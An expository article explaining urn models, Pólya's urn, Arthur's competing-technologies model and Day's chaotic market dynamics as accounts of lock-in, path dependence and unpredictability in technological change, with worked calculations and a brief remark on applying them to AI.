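# Urn models and chaotic attractors as models of technological change, and their use for AI progress

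## What the two kinds of model describe

Economists use two families of mathematical models, urn models and chaotic models, to explain why technological change is so hard to predict. Urn models describe technologies that gain adopters because they already have adopters, so chance choices made early can determine which technology prevails. Chaotic models describe systems that move irregularly even though they follow a fixed rule, with no randomness or outside disturbances. Both entered economics around 1980. Under either kind of model, someone who knows exactly how a market works may still be unable to predict where it will be in ten years.

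### The side of the road and the hula hoop

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the Stanford economist W. Brian Arthur used the example of an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time to show how early luck can decide an outcome. Drivers have no inherent preference for the left or right side of the road, but each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it. The proportions fluctuate at first. Then one side happens to get far enough ahead that the remaining drivers choose it too, and eventually everyone drives on that side. A dog running into the road, or the timing of a few traffic lights, may have been enough to determine which side it was.

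The side of the road that drivers settle on need not be the better one. Once everyone drives on one side, small inducements to individual drivers will not change the habit. Even someone who knew every driver's preferences could not predict which side would win, and Arthur warns against explaining the result afterwards by the winner's superiority. Clocks are a real example. The hands of some early clocks, such as the Uccello clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral, turned anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550 although nothing was wrong with it.

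The second example, from the economist Richard Day's *Dynamical Systems Theory and Complicated Economic Behavior* (1982), is a volatile industry, such as hula hoops or skateboards, in which firms pay for each season's production out of the previous season's revenue. While output is small, selling more brings in more money, and the industry grows. Eventually output is so large that selling more lowers the price enough to reduce revenue, and firms can't afford to make as much the next season. The smaller supply raises prices, and growth starts again.

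Under this rule, output settles at a steady level or into a regular cycle if demand is modest relative to the cost of production. If demand is large enough, booms come at irregular intervals and collapses vary in size. This happens without any recession, new law or change of taste, because each season's output follows from the last one's.

### States, attractors and chance

The state of a system is what one needs to know about it now to work out what can happen next. On the island it is the number of drivers on each side, and in Day's industry it is current output. Feedback means that the state affects its own next change. Much of the difference between the two examples comes from their feedback. The island's always reinforces a lead, while in the industry growth leads to more growth when output is low and to decline once output is high.

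A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged, and it is stable if nearby states move towards it. "Everyone on the left" and "everyone on the right" are both stable fixed points. An even split is an unstable fixed point, and Arthur compares a market of this type to a pencil standing on its point. Day's industry also has a fixed point, the output whose revenue pays for exactly the same output next season. Firms settle at this output in a small market but keep overshooting it in a large one.

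An attractor is a set of states that a system settles towards, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead there. The simplest attractor is a single stable fixed point. If drivers always joined the majority, the basin of "everyone on the left" would be every state with more drivers on the left than on the right. Real drivers are less consistent, so chance can still move the system across the boundary while the numbers are close. A regular cycle is also an attractor. The hula-hoop market has a chaotic attractor, so its motion is erratic but stays within bounds, never repeats, and magnifies small differences in the starting state exponentially. Day points out that an attractor expresses something essential about the long run but does not describe change over time. For example, we can know the range within which output will always move without knowing what it will be in the twentieth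 season.

In a random model, the same state can lead to different next states, each with some probability, so two runs of the island from the same start may end with the cars on opposite sides of the road. In a deterministic model, a state always leads to the same next state, so two runs of Day's industry from exactly the same output match in every season. But if the second run starts with an error in the tenth decimal place, the two histories eventually become unrelated.

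The difference between randomness and determinism is smaller here than it looks. Arthur defined "small events" as those outside an observer's knowledge, and he thought that someone with infinitely detailed knowledge could have named the island's winning side in advance. Ignorance limits prediction in both examples, but at different times. The island's outcome is hard to predict at the beginning and easy to predict once one side is well ahead. Castaldi and Dosi note in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty* that a chaotic market can be predicted over the short term but not over the long term.

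### Increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in

The island example assumes increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A standard or convention does so because its value comes largely from other people using it. A machine more often does so because it improves with experience, as users find faults and makers correct them. Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once actual designs had accumulated flying time. Many technologies don't have increasing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because developers use the good dam sites first.

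An urn process is a random process in which each ball added to an urn changes the odds for the colour of the next. In models of technological change, each colour stands for a technology and each ball for an adoption. The oldest example, which George Pólya devised partly to model the spread of infectious disease, starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls settles at a level that differs from one run to the next.

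Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, remarks that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this random limit and that economists tend to call it "lock-in". The word has a stronger meaning in Arthur's work, where one option takes the whole market. It is best kept for a state in which one option leads and ordinary choices or small shocks can no longer dislodge it. A share that has stopped moving at, say, 50 per cent is not locked in on that basis alone. Lock-in also need not be permanent. Castaldi and Dosi think it is seldom absolute, and they count radical innovation among the forces that end it.

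Path dependence is the broader idea that the long-run outcome depends on the order or content of earlier events. Its usual opposite is ergodicity, which means that a system's long-run averages are the same from almost every starting state. The economic historian Paul David, whom Castaldi and Dosi quote, describes path-dependent processes as "unable to shake free of their history".

Castaldi and Dosi report that increasing returns are neither necessary for path dependence nor, under certain conditions, sufficient. Arthur's paper contains a simple case in which they are not sufficient. Suppose that all adopters have identical tastes. The first picks the technology with the higher payoff, which makes that technology even more attractive, and everyone else follows. Returns increase throughout, but the order in which people arrive makes no difference and the winner is predictable.

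Path dependence also doesn't imply that an outcome is good or bad. Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right, so the island's history strongly affects which side people drive on but hardly affects their welfare. The claim that markets often lock in to inferior technologies is separate and much more contested, and Castaldi and Dosi say that controversy over it continues.

A regime shift is a large, lasting change in how a system behaves, fast compared with the periods before and after it. Day gives the example of energy, where more than half a century of growing supplies and falling costs gave way to fluctuating supplies and prices. A crash in the hula-hoop market, however violent, is part of the market's normal behaviour rather than a regime shift, and another boom will follow under the same rule.

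A real shift can come from a bifurcation, which is a change in the number, kind or stability of attractors when a parameter crosses a threshold. A parameter is a background condition, such as the size of the market, that changes slowly or not at all while the state moves quickly. Day describes a system resting near one stable state while a parameter rises slowly, with small random shocks added. One shock pushes the parameter past the point where that stable state disappears, and the system moves rapidly to another. The system stays in the new state even if the parameter then falls back to where it was. This example involves no chaos, and it is more like Arthur's island than hula hoops because a brief accident has a permanent result.

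### Share, money and performance

A technological trajectory is the direction in which people improve and adopt a technology over time. The economist Giovanni Dosi developed the idea in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), with an emphasis on improvement. Engineers in a field share a body of knowledge, a sense of which problems are worth solving and a basic model of the product. Dosi calls this a paradigm, and the trajectory is the path engineers follow as they gradually work out its possibilities. In *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, Cimoli and Dosi (1995) propose measuring a trajectory by the product's characteristics, such as an aeroplane's speed, take-off weight and range.

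They also claim that the direction of progress should show regularities across different market conditions, because what engineers know keeps improvement within fairly narrow paths even when relative prices change a good deal. They concede that the evidence is scattered. The claim seems at odds with the island and the hula hoop, which are both about irregularity or accident, because the three accounts concern different quantities.

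Arthur models a technology's share of adoption. Shares add up to one, so a gain for one technology is a loss for the others, and "winning" has a clear meaning. Day models the money and demand around a product: revenue, output and investment. These can rise or collapse for every firm in an industry at once without changing shares. Cimoli and Dosi model performance, meaning what the technology can do. Performance is not capped at 100 per cent, and because engineers build on what they already know, a slump in sales does not normally undo it.

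The three affect one another. The idea of learning from use is that a larger share leads to better performance, and better performance presumably attracts money. But evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Everyone on the island may drive on the left for a century whether cars become ten times faster or do not improve at all. Day's paper gives a more realistic example, a computer simulation of a poor farming economy with a young industrial sector. In the simulation, techniques replace one another in overlapping waves and individual crops switch abruptly from growth to decline, while the total stock of capital climbs along a smooth S-shaped curve.

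The distinction matters when people apply the models to a new field such as AI, where it is easy to confuse a chip maker's share of sales, the money going into data centres and the abilities of the systems. It also limits what each model can describe. Lock-in describes shares. Chaos requires motion that stays within bounds, so a performance measure that keeps rising cannot itself be chaotic, although its growth rate might be.

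### Where the models came from

Pólya's urn dates from the 1920s, but its use in the economics of technology began in 1983 with *A generalized urn problem and its applications*, by Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski. In the original urn, the chance that the next ball is red equals the present share of red. The generalized version lets that chance depend on the share in other ways, which is needed to represent a technology whose lead attracts adopters more than proportionally. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (1987), by the same three, describes how early random fluctuations select one of several possible long-run structures.

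The work had a base at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, Austria, which also published the paper in which Arthur describes the island. Dosi later joined the work. *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1994) builds models of diffusion in which the starting state affects both which final shares are possible and how likely each one is.

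Chaos theory reached economics from meteorology, mathematics and biology. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that simple deterministic equations can produce irregular behaviour that never repeats. In 1975 the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved a theorem that made such behaviour easy to establish in a wide class of models. By his own account, Day had analysed the model behind the hula-hoop market in the early 1960s without recognizing it as an example of chaos. He found the simulations puzzling, worked out the first few bifurcations and dropped the matter. In 1978 the mathematician Kenneth Cooke suggested that he read Lorenz. Day and Jess Benhabib, who had come across the same literature through growth theory, then used Li and Yorke's theorem to prove that chaos can occur in a variety of economic models.

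Day challenged the habit of explaining irregular business cycles by random shocks to an otherwise stable economy. *Complex Behavior in System Dynamics Models* (1981) instead offers nonlinear feedback, whose strength or direction changes with the state of the system. Day (1983), in *The Emergence of Chaos from Classical Economic Growth*, concluded that a pronounced change in an economy's behaviour need not make economists reject their understanding of how it works. Stutzer, in *Chaotic Dynamics and Bifurcation in a Macro Model*, found irregular orbits in a version of a 1950s growth model that moves in discrete steps. The original model, in continuous time, has none, which is a reason for some caution, since the chaos appeared only with a different choice about how to represent time. Benhabib (2018), in *Chaotic Dynamics in Economics*, describes the literature that followed in the 1980s, including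 attempts to find out whether economic records were chaotic or random.

The two lines of work seem to have developed largely separately. Arthur and his colleagues drew on probability theory, and Day drew on a tradition that he traces from Newton's mechanics through Poincaré to Lorenz. When Castaldi and Dosi surveyed the field some twenty years later, they still presented chaos and urns separately, with chaos under deterministic dynamics and urns under random processes. The subjects did overlap in places. Day's paper describes simulations by Peter Allen and colleagues in which a single new railway or highway puts a regional economy on a different path. Arthur could have used the same example, but Day credits the idea behind it to the chemist Ilya Prigogine's work on self-organization.

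## How an urn process turns chance into a lasting share

### Pólya's urn by hand

A Pólya urn can start with one red ball and one blue. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and by symmetry the chance of two blues is the same. Red then blue has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, as does blue then red, so the chance of drawing one of each is also 1/3. After two draws, the urn is therefore equally likely to hold three red balls and one blue, two of each, or one red and three blue.

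After n draws, each of the n + 1 possible numbers of reds has probability 1/(n + 1). With three draws, for example, exactly two reds can come up in three orders. Red-red-blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red-blue-red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The denominators count the balls in the urn, so they are the same for every order, and the numerators are the same numbers rearranged. Blue-red-red also has probability 1/12, so the chance of exactly two reds is 1/4, the same as for none, one or three. In the long run, red's share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so red is as likely to end up with about 3 per cent of the urn as with about half.

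On average, each draw leaves a colour's share unchanged. If red has a share x of n balls, the next ball is red with probability x, so the expected number of reds becomes nx + x out of n + 1 balls, which is still a share of x. When a colour gets ahead by luck, its share therefore tends neither to grow further nor to fall back. The share still settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. Once the urn holds 10,000 balls, split evenly, the total future change in the share has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

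If the urn starts with a red balls and b blue balls, red's limiting share, x, has a Beta distribution with density proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1). An extra ball changes the odds much more early on, when the urn holds few balls, than later. Red ends up with the majority in 75 per cent of runs that start with two red balls and one blue, but in only 53 per cent of runs that start with 101 red and 100 blue.

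In Pólya's urn, all orders with the same number of reds are equally likely. Because of this, as Franchini (2025) notes in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, every sequence of colours has the same probability as it would if we picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and then tossed a coin with that bias forever. Early luck makes red popular in the urn, whereas the coin's bias is fixed before the first toss. We can't tell the two processes apart from a single run, however long, so a technology's steady 70 per cent share is not by itself evidence of path dependence. We would need to run the same market several times and see whether the shares differ.

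In *Exchangeable Urn Processes*, Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1985) studied a wider class of urns that includes Pólya's. They showed that the order of adoptions carries some information about how the process works in all of these urns except Pólya's, those whose draws are independent of one another, and those that involve no chance.

### The urn function and the diagonal

The generalized urn replaces Pólya's rule with an urn function f, which gives the probability f(x) that the next ball is red when red's share is x. With n balls in the urn, the share becomes (nx + 1)/(n + 1) if the next ball is red and nx/(n + 1) if it is blue. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the average change in the share:

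average change = [f(x) − x] / (n + 1)

A graph of f shows the sign of f(x) − x. The horizontal axis is the current share of red balls, the vertical axis is the probability that the next ball is red, and the diagonal from bottom left to top right marks where the two are equal. Red's share tends to rise where the curve lies above the diagonal, because red gets more than its current share of new balls, and tends to fall where the curve lies below. The fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal.

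If the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, going from left to right, a share left of the crossing rises and a share right of it falls, so the crossing attracts. If it crosses from below to above, the share moves away from the crossing on either side. Pólya's curve is the diagonal itself, so every share is a fixed point and none attracts.

Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) confirmed this picture in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*. They proved that if f is continuous, the share converges with probability 1 to a fixed point of f. If f is also strictly between 0 and 1 everywhere, so that either colour can always come next, the share has a positive chance of converging to any fixed point where the slope of f is less than 1, and no chance of converging to one where the slope is greater than 1. A slope below 1 means the curve crosses the diagonal from above.

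The share reaches these points even though the pull towards them weakens as 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the pull can eventually move the share any distance. The random part of each step also shrinks as 1/n, but the variances of independent shocks add in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. The combined effect of all later shocks therefore shrinks towards zero, while the pull can still move the share. At a repelling point, the small shocks that remain are enough to push the share off the point, and the drift then carries it away.

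Unless either colour can always come next, the starting share can put an attracting point out of reach. Dosi and colleagues give an example in which two firms cut their prices to win market share and raise them once their share is large enough. Buyers take the cheaper product if the price gap is wide and choose partly at random if it is narrow, so f equals 0 or 1 wherever the gap is wide. The market ends up at one of two attracting points, each a different division between the firms. Either can result from a middle range of starting shares, but outside that range the starting share determines which one does.

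A curve can also touch the diagonal without crossing it, so that the share drifts towards the point on one side and away from it on the other. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* gives a test for whether the share can settle at such a point. The test divides the gap between the curve and the diagonal by the share's distance from the point, on the side from which the share approaches. The critical ratio is 1/2. Below it, the share approaches so slowly that the remaining randomness, which fades as 1/√n, may never carry it past the point.

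In *Non-Linear Urn Processes* (1987), Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski describe how they extended the theorem to any number of colours and to urn functions that change over time, provided the changes die out fast enough. With more than two colours, they also needed a quantity that falls along the average motion, as height does for a ball rolling downhill. Without it, as Pemantle points out, the shares can cycle instead of settling. Two colours don't need this condition because the share can only move back and forth along a line, so it has to settle.

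### Asking three earlier adopters

Suppose that two technologies are equally good, but new adopters don't know this. Each one asks three earlier adopters, chosen at random, and copies the majority. All three use red with probability x³, and exactly two do with probability 3x²(1 − x), so

f(x) = x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³

The curve is S-shaped. It meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1, and f(x) − x equals x(2x − 1)(1 − x), which is negative below one half and positive above it. If red has 60 per cent of the market, it gets about 65 per cent of new adopters. The slope at the even split is 1.5, steeper than the diagonal, so the market cannot stay there, and red ends up with either all of the market or none of it. If each new adopter asked one person instead of three, any share could last.

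Arthur and his colleagues give a chemical example of the same contrast. If a molecule takes the form of the first product molecule it meets, the final concentration of a given form can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If it instead takes the first form it meets twice, the final concentration can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

Dosi and colleagues made the copying imperfect. Their adopters follow the sampled majority with probability p and otherwise pick the other technology, which gives

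f(x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)(3x² − 2x³)

The slope at the even split is now 1.5 × (2p − 1), which exceeds 1 only if p is greater than 5/6. Below that value the market converges to an even split from any start. Above it the even split repels, and Franchini gives a formula for the two attracting shares:

x = ½ [1 ± √((6p − 5)/(2p − 1))]

At p = 0.9 the fraction under the root is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the stable shares are about 0.85 and 0.15. The diagram below shows the average direction of movement, with ● for a fixed point that attracts and ○ for one that repels.

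```
share of red    0             0.5             1

p = 0.8         → → → → → → → ● ← ← ← ← ← ← ←
p = 0.9         → → ● ← ← ← ← ○ → → → → ● ← ←
p = 1           ● ← ← ← ← ← ← ○ → → → → → → ●
```

The change at 5/6 is a bifurcation, and the shares are very sensitive to p just above it. In the long run, the market splits evenly at p = 0.83, but one technology gets 69 per cent at p = 0.85 and 94 per cent at p = 0.95. Larger samples lower the threshold, because a majority among more people is a more reliable sign of which technology leads. With five contacts, the threshold is about 0.77.

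Dosi and his colleagues conclude that imperfect information holds back the tendency towards monopoly. This holds in their model, but it depends on dissenters staying equally common however lopsided the market becomes. At p = 0.9, when all three of an adopter's contacts use the same technology, one adopter in ten still picks the other. If people became less willing to do that as a technology got rarer, its share would shrink further and might vanish.

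When each adopter asks only one person, any dissent stops early luck from deciding the final shares. If everyone copies the person they ask, the urn is Pólya's. If one adopter in a thousand does the opposite, the curve becomes slightly flatter than the diagonal and crosses it only at one half, so the market converges to an even split whatever happened early on. Arthur and his colleagues find a similar effect in the geography of an industry that grows by spin-offs. Early luck decides the regional shares if each new firm stays in its parent's region, but if a new firm always has some chance of settling in any other region, the shares converge to the same pattern whatever the early history.

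### When popularity counts more than proportionally

Another way to represent increasing returns is to give a technology with k adopters a weight of k^γ in attracting the next adopter. With r red and b blue balls, the next ball is red with probability r^γ / (r^γ + b^γ). A technology with twice as many adopters as the other is twice as likely to get the next adopter at γ = 1, which is Pólya's urn, and four times as likely at γ = 2. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, motivate such urns with the example of electric cars. The more people buy them, the more charging stations there are and the more money the makers have for development.

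The slope of this urn function at the even split is γ. If γ is below 1, the even split attracts, and shares even out from any start. If γ is above 1, the even split repels, and one colour takes over. After some point that colour gets every ball, which is a stronger result than its share tending to 100 per cent.

A construction that Pemantle credits to Herman Rubin explains why. Each colour has its own timer. When a colour has k balls, its timer runs for a random time, on average 1/k^γ, before adding another. The order in which the two timers go off has the same probabilities as the order of colours in the urn. At γ = 2 the average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so a colour collects infinitely many balls in a finite time. When the first colour does this, the other still has a finite number of balls, so from some point on every ball added to the urn is the first colour. At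 γ = 1 the average waits add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so both colours keep receiving balls forever.

One colour can take over very quickly. At γ = 2, starting from one ball of each colour, the chance that every later draw matches the first is 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × …, or 54 per cent.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky replace k^γ with a general weight F(k) and find the same criterion. From some point on, one colour takes every new ball if and only if the sum 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + … is finite for at least one colour. Weights such as k log k grow faster than k but still give an infinite sum. One colour's share then approaches 100 per cent, but the other colours keep gaining balls forever, and one of them comes to dominate the other losing colours. A technology's competitors can therefore still be gaining adopters when its share is close to 100 per cent.

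They also quote a formula for how large a lead must be to make eventual monopoly likely when γ is above 1. In a large market, this lead is proportional to the square root of the number of adopters. At γ = 2, a split of 56 to 44 among 100 adopters gives the leader about a 98 per cent chance of eventual monopoly. Among 10,000 adopters, a split of 5,058 to 4,942 gives about the same chance, so a market that looks evenly divided may already have a near-certain winner.

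Early luck can have a lasting effect even when the technologies' shares converge to equality. For γ between 1/2 and 1, the lead changes hands only finitely often, so one technology eventually stays ahead forever, though its lead in share keeps shrinking. For γ below 1/2, the lead keeps changing. The value 1/2 also appears in *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987), which finds that if the share converges to a single point and the slope of the curve there is below 1/2, the remaining deviations follow a bell curve whose width shrinks as 1/√n.

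All this assumes equally good technologies. Suppose instead that red is 10 per cent more attractive, so its weight is 1.1 × k^γ. Setting f(x) = x gives the following long-run results:

| γ | Red's share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 per cent, from any start |
| 0.9 | 72 per cent, from any start |
| 1 | Approaches 100 per cent, from any start, though blue keeps gaining adopters |
| 2 | 100 per cent or nothing; in a large market blue is the favourite once it has more than about 52 per cent |

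In this family of urns, the worse technology can permanently take the whole market by luck only if popularity counts more than proportionally. At γ = 1, the case people most often use to illustrate lock-in, the lasting share is random only if the two technologies are exactly equal. In Arthur's own model of competing technologies, monopoly arises instead from the payoffs of adopters with different tastes.

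### The logarithmic clock

These are results about the limit, and the limit can be a very long way off. Each new ball moves the share by [f(x) − x]/n on average, so what counts is how many balls arrive relative to the number already there. Written as a differential equation, with ln for the natural logarithm, this is

dx / d(ln n) = f(x) − x

The natural measure of time in an urn process is therefore the logarithm of the number of adoptions. From the same starting share, growth from 100 to 200 adoptions moves the share as much, on average, as growth from one million to two million.

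The equation has an exact solution for the majority of three. If we ignore chance, (2x − 1)² / [x(1 − x)] grows in proportion to total adoption, n. It is 0.167 at a share of 60 per cent and 7.11 at 90 per cent, so total adoption has to grow about 43-fold for the leader's share to rise from 60 to 90 per cent. For the share to rise from 51 to 90 per cent, total adoption has to grow more than 4,000-fold.

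The number of years this takes depends on how the market grows. If red has 60 per cent of the first 1,000 adopters and 1,000 more arrive every year, red reaches 90 per cent after about 42 years. In such a market n is proportional to time t, the equation becomes dx/dt = [f(x) − x]/t, and the share moves ever more slowly. If total adoption doubles every year instead, 43-fold growth takes only about five and a half years. With n growing as e^(gt), the equation becomes dx/dt = g[f(x) − x], and t no longer appears on the right-hand side. The market's age therefore does not slow the share, which approaches its resting place at a pace set by the market's growth rate g.

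A technology's share that has barely moved for ten years may be locked in, or the market may have added few adopters relative to those it already had.

Even when a market grows exponentially, luck matters less over time. The remaining random movement in the share shrinks as 1/√n, so it halves every two years if the market doubles every year. Early accidents therefore have only a short time to affect the share, while the drift does not slow down. Pólya's urn has no drift, so faster growth only makes the share settle sooner.

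Where the curve runs close to the diagonal, the share can approach its theoretical limit too slowly for the limit to matter, because the process advances with the logarithm of adoption. In the market where each adopter asks one person and one adopter in a thousand does the opposite, the gap between the leader's share and one half shrinks as n^(−0.002), so halving it requires adoption to grow by a factor of 2^500, or about 10^150. Pemantle remarks that many people find it counterintuitive that an urn of this type converges to an even split at all. For any market that could exist, they are right to treat the share produced by chance as lasting. Change is also slow, though less so, for the 10 per cent better technology at γ = 1, whose ratio to the competitor doubles only when the market has grown a thousandfold or more.

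Franchini shows that we can also recover the urn function from the path of the share, since f(x) = x + dx/d(ln n). Suppose a technology's share rises from 60 to 65 per cent while total adoption doubles. Then x rises by 0.05 while ln n rises by 0.69, a rate of about 0.07. The technology was therefore getting about 70 per cent of new adopters when its share was around 62.5 per cent.

This reveals the curve only at shares the market has passed through. If the share has come to rest, it shows one fixed point but not how far the basin extends on either side. Real data are also noisy, especially early on, when the share moves most. Gottfried and Grosskinsky accept that feedback functions are usually hypothetical and can barely be measured in real systems, so they try to prove results for as wide a class of functions as possible.

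## Arthur's model of two competing technologies

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, each earlier adopter adds only a fixed amount to a technology's appeal, but chance still leads to a monopoly. Arthur set out the model in the 1983 paper that describes the island. According to IIASA, the paper took six years and 14 rewrites to publish. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page counts more than 13,000 citations of the 1989 version.

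### When adopters change sides

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when their old equipment wears out, and have to choose at once. Half of them are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. An observer knows everything about them except the order in which they will arrive, so to the observer the next adopter is equally likely to be either type. With n_A and n_B as the numbers of previous adopters, the payoffs are:

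| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The first term in each cell is a natural preference, with a_R above b_R and b_S above a_S. The returns parameters r and s are what each previous adopter adds, and they are positive under increasing returns. An R-type chooses B if b_R + r·n_B is greater than a_R + r·n_A, which rearranges to

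n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r

R-types therefore abandon A once B's lead exceeds their preference gap divided by the returns parameter, and S-types abandon B once A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated the model with natural preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 and returns parameters of 0.01. The preference gap is 0.6, so either type switches when the other technology leads by more than 60 adopters.

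Until that happens, R-types choose A and S-types choose B, so A's lead follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability. Once A leads by more than 60, S-types choose A as well, and every new adopter adds to its lead. The two critical leads are absorbing barriers, meaning that the walk cannot return after reaching one. It reaches one of them with probability 1.

If the barriers are equally far away, each technology has an even chance of winning. More generally, if A needs a lead of N_A to win and B needs a lead of N_B, A's chance is N_B/(N_A + N_B), because the walk is fair, so the average final lead must be zero. Arthur's working paper and an online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, both give B's chance where A's should be.

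In the model's urn function, the next adopter chooses A with probability one half inside a band around the even split, and with probability 0 or 1 outside it. The band is a fixed number of adopters wide, so its width as a share of the market shrinks as the market grows.

### How long lock-in takes

Suppose both barriers are at distance N and the lead is d. After the next adopter it is d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of (d + 1)² and (d − 1)² is d² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by one per adopter on average. It equals N² when the walk reaches a barrier, so lock-in takes N² adopters on average. Halving the returns parameter doubles N and so quadruples the average number of adopters before lock-in.

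With Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar's values, N is 60 and lock-in takes 3,600 adopters on average. They ran the model ten times with 10,000 adopters and report that it always locks in, although not necessarily before the end of the run. When they halved the returns parameters to 0.005, which raises N to 120 and the average wait to 14,400 adopters, lock-in often did not occur within 10,000 adopters. The random-walk formula gives about a 95 per cent chance of lock-in within 10,000 adopters in the first case and about 45 per cent in the second, so the simulations match the theory.

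Lock-in is hard to see in the market shares at first. If A's lead reaches 60 after 3,600 adopters, A has 1,830 adopters and B has 1,770, which gives A a share of 50.8 per cent. B will never gain another adopter, but A's share won't reach 90 per cent until the market has grown to 17,700 adopters.

Weaker returns also make the result depend less on chance when one type of adopter outnumbers the other, because the longer walk gives a small majority more time to affect the result. If 51 per cent of adopters are R-types, A wins about 92 per cent of the time with barriers at 60 and about 99 per cent with barriers at 120. The online appendix gives the formula.

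Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar then supposed that adopters cannot perceive a difference in adoption smaller than 5 per cent of the market, and follow their natural preference when the difference is smaller than that. Nine runs out of ten avoided lock-in, because the lead needed to change an adopter's choice grows with the market once the market exceeds 1,200, where 5 per cent is a lead of 60. At 10,000 adopters the lead needed is 500, whereas a fair random walk is typically only about 100 from zero by then. They got similar results when adopters kept to their preferred technology unless switching would raise their payoff by at least 5 per cent. That threshold also grows with the market, because payoffs do.

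### Constant, diminishing and increasing returns

Arthur compares the three kinds of returns on four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Constant | Diminishing | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | An observer can forecast the shares in advance, with an error that shrinks to zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flexible | A small change in payoffs, at any stage, alters some later choices | No | Yes | No |
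| Ergodic | Different orders of arrival almost always lead to the same shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficient | Adopters do not miss options that would have paid more | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

Under constant returns, r and s are zero, so every adopter chooses the technology they naturally prefer. The lead is a random walk without barriers, and its typical size after n adopters is √n. A's share differs from one half by the lead divided by 2n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the technologies end up splitting the market evenly. A small subsidy has no effect because it is too small to outweigh any adopter's preference.

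Under diminishing returns, r and s are negative, and adopters stop choosing whichever technology gets too far ahead. The barriers now reflect the walk back towards zero instead of absorbing it, so the lead stays within fixed limits and the market again splits evenly. A small subsidy moves a barrier that the walk keeps hitting, so it changes some adopters' choices, but it may not change the long-run shares.

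Under increasing returns, an observer can predict that one technology will take the market and calculate the odds, but can't tell which one will win. The effect of a subsidy depends on when it begins. With Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar's first set of values, a permanent subsidy of 0.1 to adopters of B from the start moves B's barrier from 60 to 50 and A's from 60 to 70, which raises B's chance of winning from 50 to 58 per cent. Once A leads by 1,000, its popularity is worth 10 to every adopter. A subsidy to B that begins then changes nothing if it is below 9.4, and sends every new adopter to B if it is above 10.6. Between those values, the two types choose differently. Arthur calls such attempts to keep a balance a "razor-edge" and recommends that governments with a clear favourite support it at the outset.

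Even a large improvement in the losing technology can come too late to break a lock-in. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar simulated a breakthrough in B after A had captured two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters. They raised S-types' natural preference for B from 0.8 to 8 and R-types' from 0.2 to 2, and cut each type's preference for A to a tenth of its earlier value, but the lock-in never broke. In a market of 5,000, for example, a two-thirds share gives A a lead worth almost 17, about twice the S-types' new preference gap. Setting s to zero did tend to restore an even market, because S-types then gained nothing from A's popularity and went back to B.

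### When the losing technology would have been better

In the symmetric version of the model, total payoffs are the same whichever technology wins, because one type's gain equals the other's loss. Suppose instead that S-types have a preference gap of 1.2, twice the R-types' gap of 0.6. Total payoffs are then higher if everyone adopts B than if everyone adopts A. With returns parameters of 0.01, A needs a lead of 120 to win and B needs a lead of only 60, but A still wins one time in three.

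A technology that improves fast can also lose because it starts badly. *Dynamic Modeling of Competing Technology Designs, Pricing and Consumer Dynamics* (Fellman, Groothuis and colleagues, 2007) restates Arthur's 1989 definition of efficiency, which covers this case. A process is path-efficient if the less-adopted technology, developed as far as the leader, would never have had a higher payoff. In Arthur's numerical example, the first adopter of A gets a payoff of 10 and the first adopter of B gets 4, but B's payoff rises faster. All adopters have the same tastes, so everyone chooses A.

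Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that the size of the loss depends on who benefits from later adoption. If everyone's payoff rises as others join, as with a telephone network, B is the better choice once there are more than 30 adopters. If early adopters keep their initial payoff, B has to make up for its poor early returns, and they calculate that it is better only once there are more than 50.

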